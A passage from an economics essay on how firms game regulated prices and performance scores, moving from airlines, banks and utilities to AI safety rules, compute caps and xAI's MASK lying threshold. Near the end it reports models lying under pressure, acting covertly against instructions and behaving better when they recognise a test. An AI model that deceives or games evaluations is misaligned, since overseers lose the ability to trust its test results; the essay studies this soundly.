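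Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) used the Californian example to estimate what the whole system cost passengers. Their report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), built on a study by the Berkeley economist Theodore Keeler. GAO calculated the fares that would have covered the national airlines' costs, including a normal return for investors, if those airlines had sold 60 per cent of their seats, fitted more seats into each plane and used their planes for more hours a year. The load factors in the table below come from GAO's figures for seat-miles offered and sold by all the airlines the Board licensed. The other columns cover only the national airlines, which carried almost 90 per cent of the traffic.

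| Year | Load factor | Actual fares above estimated fares | Avoidable cost to passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 51.0% | 52% | $1.8 billion |
| 1970 | 49.7% | 35% | $1.4 billion |
| 1971 | 48.6% | 36% | $1.6 billion |
| 1972 | 52.6% | 36% | $1.8 billion |
| 1973 | 52.2% | 29% | $1.6 billion |
| 1974 | 55.9% | 22% | $1.5 billion |

These sums are large for an industry whose national airlines had domestic revenue of $5.4 billion in 1969 and $8.5 billion in 1974. They also leave out people who did not fly because of the price. Under GAO's assumption about how travellers respond to price, the lower fares would have increased air travel in 1969 from 96 billion passenger-miles to 165 billion.

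GAO's auditors tested the estimate by changing one assumption at a time. With the share of coach seats that airlines actually filled, the annual saving falls to between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. With the actual number of seats on the planes, it falls to between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion. So at the low end, roomy cabins account for more of the cost than unsold seats do. But GAO thought its cost model overstated the cost of short flights, and that a better model could have raised the estimated saving to as much as $2.5 billion.

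Airlines earned roughly normal returns throughout, even though Keeler estimated that fares on busy routes were 20 to 95 per cent above the competitive level. Stigler's argument predicts this, but interstate trucking companies, whose rates the government also regulated, kept unusually high profits. This may be because a shipper gains less from a half-empty truck than a passenger does from a half-empty plane, which would have left truckers with fewer good ways to compete on service.

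### Interest ceilings and bank branches

For banks, the regulated price was the interest they paid on deposits. In 1933 Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and told the Federal Reserve to cap the interest on savings. The Federal Reserve did both through Regulation Q. *Requiem for Regulation Q* (Gilbert, 1986) reviews what these limits did and why they ended.

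The ban grew out of an old complaint that small banks kept their spare money in large banks in New York and other cities. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* explains that critics blamed the interest on these balances for draining money from local communities. As with airlines, the government also restricted newcomers, limiting new banks in areas that already had enough.

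The ceilings on savings interest had little effect until the 1960s, because they were usually above what banks wanted to pay. Market interest rates then rose past them. Suppose a bank can earn 8 per cent on loans but may pay savers only 5. Each deposit of $1,000 brings in $30 a year before expenses, and the bank can spend some of that on attracting the deposit. If the return on loans rises to 12 per cent and the ceiling stays at 5, the deposit brings in $70, and it is worth spending much more to attract it. Rising interest rates thus gave banks more reason to spend on attracting customers, as fare increases had for airlines.

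Banks gave new depositors toasters and blankets, and processed cheques below cost. Regulators regarded an expensive gift as disguised interest, so they capped gifts as well. One version of the rule allowed a gift worth up to $10 for a deposit below $5,000 and up to $20 for a larger one. Banks could still open more branches, which many customers valued more than gifts.

In a 1976 study, Lawrence White analysed bank branches as a form of quality that banks offer when they cannot offer a better rate. He found more branches in metropolitan areas where deposits were spread among more banks, much as airlines had lower load factors on routes with more competitors. State law in Illinois and Texas barred most branches, so banks there had to compete in other ways.

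Savers eventually found ways to avoid the ceilings. When other investments, such as government bills, paid much more than a bank could, people with enough money moved it into them. In 1970 the Treasury raised the smallest bill it sold from $1,000 to $10,000, which kept many small savers out. Money market funds then gave them access by pooling small sums to buy bills and similar assets. The funds' holdings grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982. In 1981 government bills paid more than 15 per cent at times, while the ceiling on an ordinary bank savings account was 5.25 per cent. Banks could not make up for a gap that wide by offering more nearby branches.

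President Carter signed a law in March 1980 to phase out the ceilings on interest rates for savings. In remarks reprinted in Financial History (2016), he called them "a serious inequity that favors rich investors over the average savers". The last ceilings ended in 1986, but the ban on paying interest on businesses' current accounts lasted until 2011.

### What customers got for the money

Passengers and depositors did get something for the prices they paid. In the invented example, a fare of $40 supports eight flights a day and a fare of $60 supports twelve. If flights are evenly spaced over 16 hours, then with eight flights the nearest departure is on average 30 minutes from the time a passenger wants, and with twelve it is 20 minutes. The passenger pays an extra $20 to save an average of 10 minutes, which is worthwhile only to someone who values an hour at $120 or more. Emptier planes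 also add some comfort and a better chance of a last-minute seat. Even so, a business traveller whose employer pays is far more likely to want this trade than a family on holiday.

Actual passengers seem to have felt the same way. Levine noted that people were joining bird-watching societies to qualify for cheap charter flights to Europe, even if they landed in Glasgow when they wanted London. Levine was campaigning for deregulation, but Borenstein and Rose cite more systematic work with the same result. It found that, on reasonable estimates of what passengers' time was worth, planes were emptier than they should have been except on fairly short routes served by a single airline.

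In 1976 Levine thought Congress was unlikely to deregulate the airlines, but it did so two years later. Airlines could then still offer the old service at the old price if passengers wanted it, but they mostly filled their planes instead. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007), an earlier version of the same chapter, puts the load factor at 77 per cent in 2005. Average fares that year were about 30 per cent below what the Board's old formula would have produced, a gain to passengers of roughly $28 billion.

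But the formula was still based on airlines selling only 55 per cent of their seats. If regulated airlines would have filled their planes as well as deregulated ones did by 2005, the gain shrinks by about 72 per cent. Fuller planes may account for most of the benefit of deregulation, and the calculation leaves out the comfort that passengers lost. Fares had also been falling before 1978. After inflation, they fell by 2.2 per cent a year between 1966 and 1976, and by 3.4 per cent a year in the following decade.

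The evidence that banks opened too many branches is weaker. The number of branches in the United States kept rising for more than 20 years after the ceilings on interest rates ended. This was partly because states were lifting their own restrictions on branches, but customers evidently wanted many branches even when banks could compete on interest. The gifts to depositors are easier to judge, because most savers would rather have had the money. Those with the least money also had the fewest ways to get a market rate elsewhere.

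With prices fixed, airlines and banks competed in other ways that were often wasteful but mostly not for show. Airlines ran extra flights and banks opened extra branches, and customers could easily tell whether these were useful. Braniff's advertisements about its flight attendants' designer uniforms were closer to pure display, but they cost far less than planes.

### Where rivalry might go under a cap on AI progress

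These rules controlled prices, not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration regulated airline safety separately. Some supporters of Regulation Q hoped it would make banks safer, because banks that paid less interest would make fewer risky loans, but it set no standard for the loans themselves.

Current AI rules don't fix prices or capabilities, so they don't give developers extra profit to compete away. The airlines' experience is more relevant to rules that would limit how fast or at what scale companies train new models.

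In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the closest proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. It does not propose a halt to training.

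In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic has begun with its own limits. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei's proposed law would require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

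Larsen and Dean (2026) offer a more precise version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and no more than 15 per cent could go to research and development that makes models more capable. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They also illustrate a milder reallocation, in which research on capabilities falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and other research rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

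No AI company has worked under a legal cap like this, so we can only infer where rivalry would go. The illustration suggests that most of the freed computing power would go to customers. Developers could use it to cut prices, which the cap would not fix. Because they could compete on price, unlike the airlines, they would have less need to spend their profits on the equivalent of empty seats. Developers could also let each model work longer on every request, which often produces better answers, so they would still compete partly on capability, but with higher running costs.

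Developers would probably also put more effort into products such as tools for lawyers or engineers, and much of that work would be useful. Competition over distribution looks more like the airlines' extra flights. If two developers bid to be the standard assistant on a phone, the winner gains mostly at the loser's expense, and users gain little unless the payment makes the phone cheaper.

Use inside the company is the hardest of these to judge. A developer allowed to train fewer large models has more reason to get the most out of those it has, including by using them to search for more efficient training methods, which would weaken the cap. Larsen and Dean therefore count internal use for capability research towards the limit, but they concede that such research is hard to define crisply and has many borderline cases. A company could also hide or misreport some of its computing. Anthropic's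 14-day wait has a similar boundary, since it covers research aimed at improving capabilities but not other internal uses.

A cap on capability work might not move much effort to actual safety. If a rule limited the previous section's hypothetical developer to 50 units of capability work, the developer would put 45 of its other 50 units into visible safety and only 5 into actual safety. The example also leaves out products and distribution, which would compete for the same effort.

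The airlines' capacity agreements are a closer precedent for Amodei's second step than the fares. The airlines could agree to cut flights only because the Board approved, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between AI companies would raise legal difficulties and need government support. A joint limit on training would also save every participant money, much as cutting flights did. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch anyway.

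Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the call to slow down comes from the company that is currently winning, though the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to it. A cap on how fast each company may improve its models would keep the leader ahead, while a cap on the scale of training would allow the others to catch up. The Civil Aeronautics Board's rules protected the established airlines as a group, and Levine noted that a lawyer for their trade association had drafted the law.

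## Rewarded spending and rewarded scores at utilities

Airlines and banks competed for customers on whatever their regulators did not control. Most electricity and water companies have no competitors, so their regulators have to provide the incentives. Some regulators have rewarded these companies for the capital they invest, and others for the scores they achieve.

### Paying for capital

An American electricity company traditionally charged prices that covered its running costs plus a return on its capital, the money invested in power stations, cables and other equipment. The regulator set the rate of return. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, asked what the company would do if that rate was higher than the return its investors demanded.

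In their model the company uses K dollars of capital and L units of labour, which can stand for fuel and other running costs too. Its revenue, R, depends on both. A unit of labour costs w, and a dollar of capital costs r a year. The regulator permits a return of s on each dollar of capital, and s is higher than r. The company maximizes its profit,

R − wL − rK

within the regulator's limit,

R − wL ≤ sK

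When the company is at the limit, its profit is (s − r)K, so it can earn more only by using more capital. It stops when further equipment would bring in too little revenue to earn the permitted return. The standard conditions for a maximum describe that point using a multiplier, λ, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much profit would rise if the regulator relaxed the limit by a dollar. One more unit of labour then brings in revenue of exactly w, its true cost. One more dollar of capital brings in only

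r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

This is less than r. The company treats capital as cheaper than it is, so it produces electricity with more capital and less labour than the cheapest method requires.

Suppose a company can build either of two power stations with the same output. Investors demand 6 per cent a year and the regulator permits 8. (The example ignores wear and tear.)

| Yearly amounts, except capital | Station A | Station B |
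|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1,000 million | $1,400 million |
| Fuel and staff | $60 million | $40 million |
| True cost, with capital at 6% | $120 million | $124 million |
| Customers' bills, with capital at 8% | $140 million | $152 million |
| Profit beyond what investors demand | $20 million | $28 million |

The company prefers B, although A is cheaper. Customers pay an extra $12 million a year for B, of which shareholders get $8 million and the other $4 million is wasted. Cutting the permitted return to 7 per cent only halves the company's gain from choosing B. Investors would not pay for either station if the return were below 6 per cent.

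In early tests of the theory, Courville (1974), Spann (1974) and Petersen (1975) found that regulated electricity companies used too much capital, but Boyes (1976) found no such effect. The theory assumes that the regulator adjusts prices constantly. Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, pointed out that regulators left prices alone for long periods, during which a company could keep any money it saved.

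Better evidence came after some states, but not others, stopped regulating power stations this way in the late 1990s. In *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Control*, Fowlie (2010) studied coal-fired plants that had to comply with a new limit on smog-forming pollution. The plants could buy permits, make cheap adjustments, or install expensive equipment that removed most of the pollution. Deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned ones to choose the expensive equipment.

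Cicala (2015), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared deregulated plants with similar plants that remained under regulation. The deregulated plants chose less capital-intensive ways to control sulphur, and the price they paid for coal fell by about 12 per cent, though the price they paid for gas did not. Coal contracts vary a good deal and are hard for a regulator to judge, whereas gas has a visible market price. So excess capital was only part of the problem. Regulated companies could also pass their fuel costs on to customers, and they bargained less hard where nobody could easily check the result.

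Fowlie also found a benefit from the regulated companies' spending. The expensive equipment removed more pollution, and because deregulated plants installed less of it, more of the permitted pollution came from states with severe air quality problems. Paying for an input can be wasteful and still produce some of the intended benefit if the input has little other use.

### Edison's surveys and injury records

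In the 1990s the California Public Utilities Commission offered Southern California Edison, a large electricity company, bonuses for satisfying its customers and keeping its staff free of injury. The data behind those bonuses were false or misleading from 1997 to 2003, according to the commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008).

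A survey firm telephoned customers and asked them to rate Edison's service from 1 to 5, or 5+ if they were delighted. In the first years of the scheme, Edison received $2 million for each percentage point by which the share of 5s and 5+s exceeded 67 per cent, up to $10 million a year. It lost money on the same scale if the share fell below 61 per cent.

The worst manipulation was by the planners, who design electrical connections for customers' building projects. They handed out coffee cups and golf balls with "5+" slogans, and some told customers that any score below 5 was a failure. Some also kept dissatisfied customers out of the survey by leaving the telephone number blank, scrambling its digits, or substituting the number of a relative, a colleague or a customer known to be friendly. Meter readers could pick who was surveyed without falsifying anything, because the survey firm could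 call only those customers whom the meter reader had selected by pressing a button after a conversation.

Edison lost half its experienced planners in 1996, yet its customer satisfaction scores then rose by 20 to 30 per cent. The California Public Utilities Commission attributed the rise to manipulation that managers had encouraged. Edison replied that the falsified telephone numbers were too few to matter, and its expert witness noted that scores hardly changed in 2004 and 2005, after the manipulation had stopped. This is a reasonable objection to the Commission's view of how much the manipulation raised scores. But Edison had also increased its planners from 116 in 1997 to 296 in 2004, so better service may have kept scores steady when the manipulation ended.

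The injury data were easier to check. An internal audit found that Edison had left more than 100 injuries out of its official log for 1998, so the company reported a fall of 8 per cent instead of an increase of at least 4 per cent. In 2003 it reported 49 first-aid cases, but that total left out another 286 at a single power station. Some supervisors let injured employees record lost time as holiday or sick leave. Safety managers at a nuclear plant pressed doctors to close wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*.

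Employees' bonuses caused much of the underreporting. Some depended on a whole group's injury record, so a worker who reported a sprain could cost colleagues money. The state's target added to the pressure. The Commission based it on the company's past figures, so hiding injuries in one year made the next target harder to meet honestly. The Commission lowered the target from 13.0 injuries per 200,000 hours worked to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003.

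An anonymous letter in March 2003 alerted a senior vice president to the false telephone numbers. Edison's auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. After a second letter that November, the company hired outside lawyers. In March 2004 it reported their findings to the Commission, whose staff then found more extensive misconduct than Edison had reported. In September 2008 the Commission ordered Edison to refund $80.7 million, including some money it had collected from customers to pay staff bonuses. Edison also had to give up another $35 million in bonuses it had requested and pay a $30 million fine.

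### Southern Water's samples

Southern Water provides water and sewage services in south-east England. Its treatment works clean sewage before releasing it into rivers and the sea, and samples of the released water determine whether a works has met its permit. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, charges companies penalties for poor performance. According to Ofwat's June 2019 notice of a proposed fine, Southern Water avoided such penalties from 2010 to 2017 by misreporting its results (Ofwat, 2019).

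Southern Water employees knew when samples were due. At some treatment works they stopped treated water from flowing out at those times, partly by taking sewage away in tankers, so there was nothing to sample. Ofwat also found that the company had delayed necessary investment, which led to breakdowns and illegal spills. By January 2019 the company had itself identified 991 actual or possible threats to its permit compliance across 245 treatment works, according to Utility Week's *Breakdown*.

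A large investigation by Ofwat revealed the misreporting. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for the permits, had begun a separate criminal investigation in 2016, according to its *Ofwat announces £126 million penalty for Southern Water*. Ofwat reduced its fine from £37.7 million to £3 million because Southern Water agreed to return about £123 million to customers. In 2021 a court fined the company another £90 million for thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015.

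Of Ofwat's £126 million, £91.2 million was penalties that the company should already have paid, so being caught cost it only about £35 million more than honest reporting would have. On those figures, misreporting pays unless the chance of being caught is above 72 per cent. A similar calculation for Edison gives 79 per cent, if honest data would have earned it none of the money. These calculations leave out interest, criminal fines and ruined careers, all of which add to the deterrent. Even so, a regulator that catches half of all cheats would need much larger fines than these to deter them.

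### When service improved with the score

Scores can also improve service. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010), in *Incentive regulation, service quality, and standards in U.S. electricity distribution*, found that power cuts lasted longer at American electricity companies whose regulators rewarded them for cutting costs, except where the regulator had also set standards for service quality. In 2000, Italy's regulator began to reward and penalize local electricity networks based on how long their customers went without power. That time fell by more than half over the following years, although part of the improvement might have happened anyway, since Italian networks started from a poor record.

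The Edison and Southern Water schemes both depended on measurements that the company could shape before anyone outside saw them. Edison's planners influenced who answered the survey, and Southern Water's staff controlled what was flowing when the sample was due. A power cut is easier to verify than a customer's satisfaction, because customers notice it and network equipment can record when it began and ended.

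### Counting teams, auditors and tests

Several AI rules also call for inputs, such as the safety teams and external auditors in the White House accord. The Averch–Johnson model doesn't apply directly, because a utility's customers paid it a profit on every dollar of capital, while an AI developer pays for its own safety team. The developer is more likely to supply the required input as cheaply as possible. For example, it could move the engineers who filter spam or adjust a chatbot's tone into a department with "safety" in its name. If a government contract or an investor's checklist gave credit for each team member, the developer's position would be closer to the utility's, and it might keep hiring after new staff stopped making its models safer.

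A developer can quickly run another public set of multiple-choice questions, whereas a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs volunteers, supervision and weeks or months. When xAI assessed whether its model Grok 4.20 could help someone make a biological weapon, the results it published came from five public benchmarks (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026). The model beat the human baseline on three and equalled it on a fourth. xAI responded to these results by adding filters on dangerous requests, but it would probably have learned little more from a sixth benchmark of the same kind.

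The pollution equipment in Fowlie's study suggests a way to choose better inputs, because a plant owner cannot easily use it for anything except removing pollution. An outside evaluator with full access to a model before release is a similar input, while members of an internal team can work on products instead.

### xAI's limit on lying

A score can also serve as a condition for release. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a risk framework with an unusually precise rule. The company would release a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as speaking for a company with something to hide, and then asks in a neutral setting what the model believes. The answer given under pressure counts as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and the answer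 contradicts it.

The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the test had almost nothing to do with the danger of a model turning against its developers. The limit was also loose, since a model could lie 49 times in 100 and pass.

Within days, xAI released a coding model that lied on 71.9 per cent of the questions. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says the result raised no serious concern because the company intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledges that the model can work as a general chatbot. It also suggests that safety training may have been partly responsible for the lying, because that training taught the model to answer every request that had no clear harmful purpose. The model answered almost none of the requests in xAI's test of harmful requests. If the company's explanation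 is right, work on one safety score made another worse, as the multitask model would predict.

The company's reason for the exception is weak, because a coding model often works for long periods without supervision, and a false report that it has fixed a fault can do real damage. xAI evidently came to see the problem, since it later built its own test of whether coding models claim to have done work they haven't.

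xAI's next models were close to its limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that Grok 4 Fast scored 47 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 63 per cent when it did not. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking then scored 49 per cent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with xAI's limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 49 is hardly distinguishable from 51. The result fits the prediction that close scores will land on the side of a limit that suits the developer, but a single score can't show that xAI aimed for it.

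| Model | Lies on MASK | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | As used by xAI in 2025 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | As used by xAI in 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | As used by xAI in 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | As used by xAI in 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | "Modified" by xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | Obvious role-play no longer counts as lying |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | As for Grok 4.5 |

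The drop from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent coincided with a change in grading. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this change, since an actor who recites a false line isn't deceiving anyone. But the card gives no score under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. It also calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses the same grading and records a slightly worse score.

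The coding model's release broke no law because SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, was not yet in force. xAI kept the 50 per cent limit in the version of its framework that it wrote for SB 53 in December 2025. Fining a company for missing its own target gives it more reason to meet the target, but also more reason to choose one it is sure to meet.

### What a safety score measures

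Even an honestly reported score may measure something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. They combined the results of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. That score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely this score correlated with the models' results on various safety tests.

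Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, and the correlation was about as high for a test of moral judgement. A developer could therefore raise both scores by training a larger model, without working on safety. The correlation was low for some other measures, including one of how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. On a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models were less safe.

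A high correlation makes a test's score weak evidence of how much a company has invested in safety beyond improving its models generally. The test can still be useful, since a model that knows more may really mislead people less. The models in the study are now old, and developers use many newer tests. MASK was partly a response to the correlation problem. It separates honesty from knowledge by not counting a model's sincere mistakes as lies.

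Newer models raise a different difficulty because they can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and records of tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. For a randomly chosen test and real case, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans.

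Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably in a test, and it misbehaved less when it did. When the researchers removed these remarks from its written reasoning, covert actions became more common. Part of the improvement, though not necessarily most of it, therefore came from the model noticing the test.

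In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Developers have begun to measure the problem. In its audits of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model mentioned being tested in 9 per cent of cases, and warned that it might also notice tests without mentioning them.

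The result can resemble Southern Water's samples, which were clean because staff knew when sampling was due. With AI, this can happen without any employee cheating. If a company trains a model until its safety scores are good, and the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the training may reward that recognition. The company may then believe the scores as much as its customers do.

### The AI Safety Index

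The best-known public score for whole companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Twice a year, it gives leading developers letter grades like those used in American schools. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" by making developers' practices comparable. The index is therefore a deliberate attempt to get developers to compete on safety.

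For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Much of the index rewards disclosure. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in six subjects, so information sharing counts as much as current harms. If Meta raised its grade for information sharing from D+ to B+, its overall score would rise from 1.32 to about 1.65, even if its models stayed the same. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organized against building superintelligence before there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can also lose marks here for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

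The three leading companies each earned their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Companies would likely get such grades if they put their effort into what outsiders can see. But the grades also have an innocent explanation, since publishing a model's instructions is easy and nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of systems that capable.

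The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, so it assumes official reports are truthful. It does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore move up in the institute's index by writing a better account of the same security, but might gain nothing by improving its security without publicizing it.

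Some features make the index harder to exploit than Edison's survey. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a subject, so a company can't calculate the easiest way to get a better grade. The institute also adds indicators, most recently for serious incidents and military use. Good test results alone do not earn a high rank. Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks but received a D− overall, partly because it has no published safety framework.

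Nobody has yet shown that the index changes how companies behave. Five of the nine answered the survey in 2026, and xAI failed to do so for the first time. The improvements that the institute credits to Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth, are a more detailed framework and rewards for people who find dangerous flaws in its models. Paying outside testers for finding real flaws may well make those models safer. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that all four of the highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Although the experts criticized them for it, the companies evidently found a lower grade easier to accept than keeping the promises.

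## Thresholds and definitions that companies apply to themselves

A company can avoid a safety duty that applies only above a threshold, such as an amount of computing, a level of capability or an amount of harm, by staying below it. Near the threshold, a small change can save a company a great deal. It can train a slightly smaller model or choose a measurement method that puts its model just below the threshold. It can also persuade legislators to move the threshold.

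If smaller models are less dangerous, training one may be what the legislators wanted. But a threshold often measures something easy to count instead of the danger itself, so a company can lower the count without reducing the danger. This is even easier when the company does the counting. Both problems have occurred in banking, where researchers have unusually good data.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

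Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital is expensive, so banks usually prefer to hold as little as the rules allow. International rules that Germany adopted in 2007 let banks use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula converted the estimate into a capital requirement, so that risky loans would need more capital than safe ones.

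Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company that has a 1.5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. Under the formula, with the usual assumptions about the length of the loan and the loss after a default, the bank must hold about €8.4 million of capital. If the bank's model puts the chance of default at 0.75 per cent instead, the requirement falls by more than a fifth, to €6.6 million, even though the loan is no safer.

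Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, checked banks' own risk estimates against records of individual German loans. Banks systematically underreported risk, and they did so more where they had more to gain. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Behn and colleagues found that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted.

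Defaults above the forecast could be bad luck, especially in years that included a financial crisis. The three economists therefore compared loans to the same firm in the same year, as they explain in a research brief for the Cato Institute. When a bank's own estimate determined its capital requirement, the bank reported lower risk and made a larger error. Yet it also charged a higher interest rate, which it would have had little reason to do if it believed its own low estimate.

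Only larger banks adopted the models, and they gained at the expense of smaller ones. Letting companies measure their own risk most benefits those that can afford a department to do it. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) recommend simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. This ratio leaves banks much less room to manipulate their estimates, but it requires as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which gives banks a reason to prefer the risky loan. Rules that track risk more closely usually require more information from the company, which the company may distort in its own favor.

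### Smaller on the last day of the year

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, also scores the largest banks every year on how much damage their failure would do. The score is a weighted average of a bank's share of the world total on 12 measures of activity, with each point equal to a hundredth of a per cent. A bank with 130 points or more must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises by half a percentage point at 230 points and at each of the next few 100-point steps. Ten of the 12 measures, which carry about 87 per cent of the weight, use figures from the last day of the bank's financial year.

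A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets might score 136 for most of the year. If it temporarily reduced its lending to other banks in late December, a practice called window dressing, it could score 129 on the last day and avoid a requirement for €5 billion of capital. It could then rebuild the lending in January.

*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) estimated quarterly scores for 166 banks in the European Union between 2014 and 2020. At the end of the year, scores fell by about 5 points for an ordinary bank, about 8 for banks that had to report their figures for the scoring, and nearly 20 for those officially important enough to need the extra capital. Some banks in this last group cut their scores by more than 70 points. Without the year-end falls, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, including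 three that had stayed off the list of important banks altogether. Together, the 13 banks saved an estimated €31 billion of capital a year.

Banks may shrink in December for other reasons, such as taxes, contributions to deposit insurance, or customers who want cash at the end of the year. Two comparisons suggest that the capital requirement matters too. Important banks with less capital to spare shrank more than those with more. Some important banks already faced a national requirement at least as high as the international one, so a lower international score would not have reduced the capital they needed. These banks shrank no more than other reporting banks did.

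The count of 13 is less certain, because the world totals are known only for the end of each year and Garcia and colleagues had to estimate them for the other quarters. If every other bank also shrank sharply in December, the count falls only to 11. But the count of 13 compares estimated scores in other quarters with official ones in December. If estimates are used for December as well, it falls to 9.

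Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, also found that the banks that shrank most were those with the most to gain and those whose balance sheets were easiest to adjust. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, studied derivatives that banks trade directly with each other and with customers, not on an exchange. They found that the scoring system accounts for about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, or 3 to 5 per cent of global activity.

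The rule works as intended if a bank shrinks permanently, but a bank that shrinks for only a few days in December would do just as much damage if it failed in June. In 2024 the Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" and proposed averaging over the year, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"* (2024). With monthly averages, the imaginary bank's single good month would lower its score only from 136 to 135.4. Garcia and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which American regulators' greater use of averages undid much of an earlier form of window dressing.

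A smoother scale would also help. If the requirement rose gradually, by half a percentage point for every 100 points, the bank's seven-point cut would save it €175 million of capital instead of €5 billion.

### How Boeing kept the 737 MAX out of the simulator

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new plane. The update, the 737 MAX, would be much cheaper for airlines that already flew the 737 to adopt if their pilots could switch to it without simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need for a new version of a plane, on a scale from A to E. At level B, a computer course is enough.

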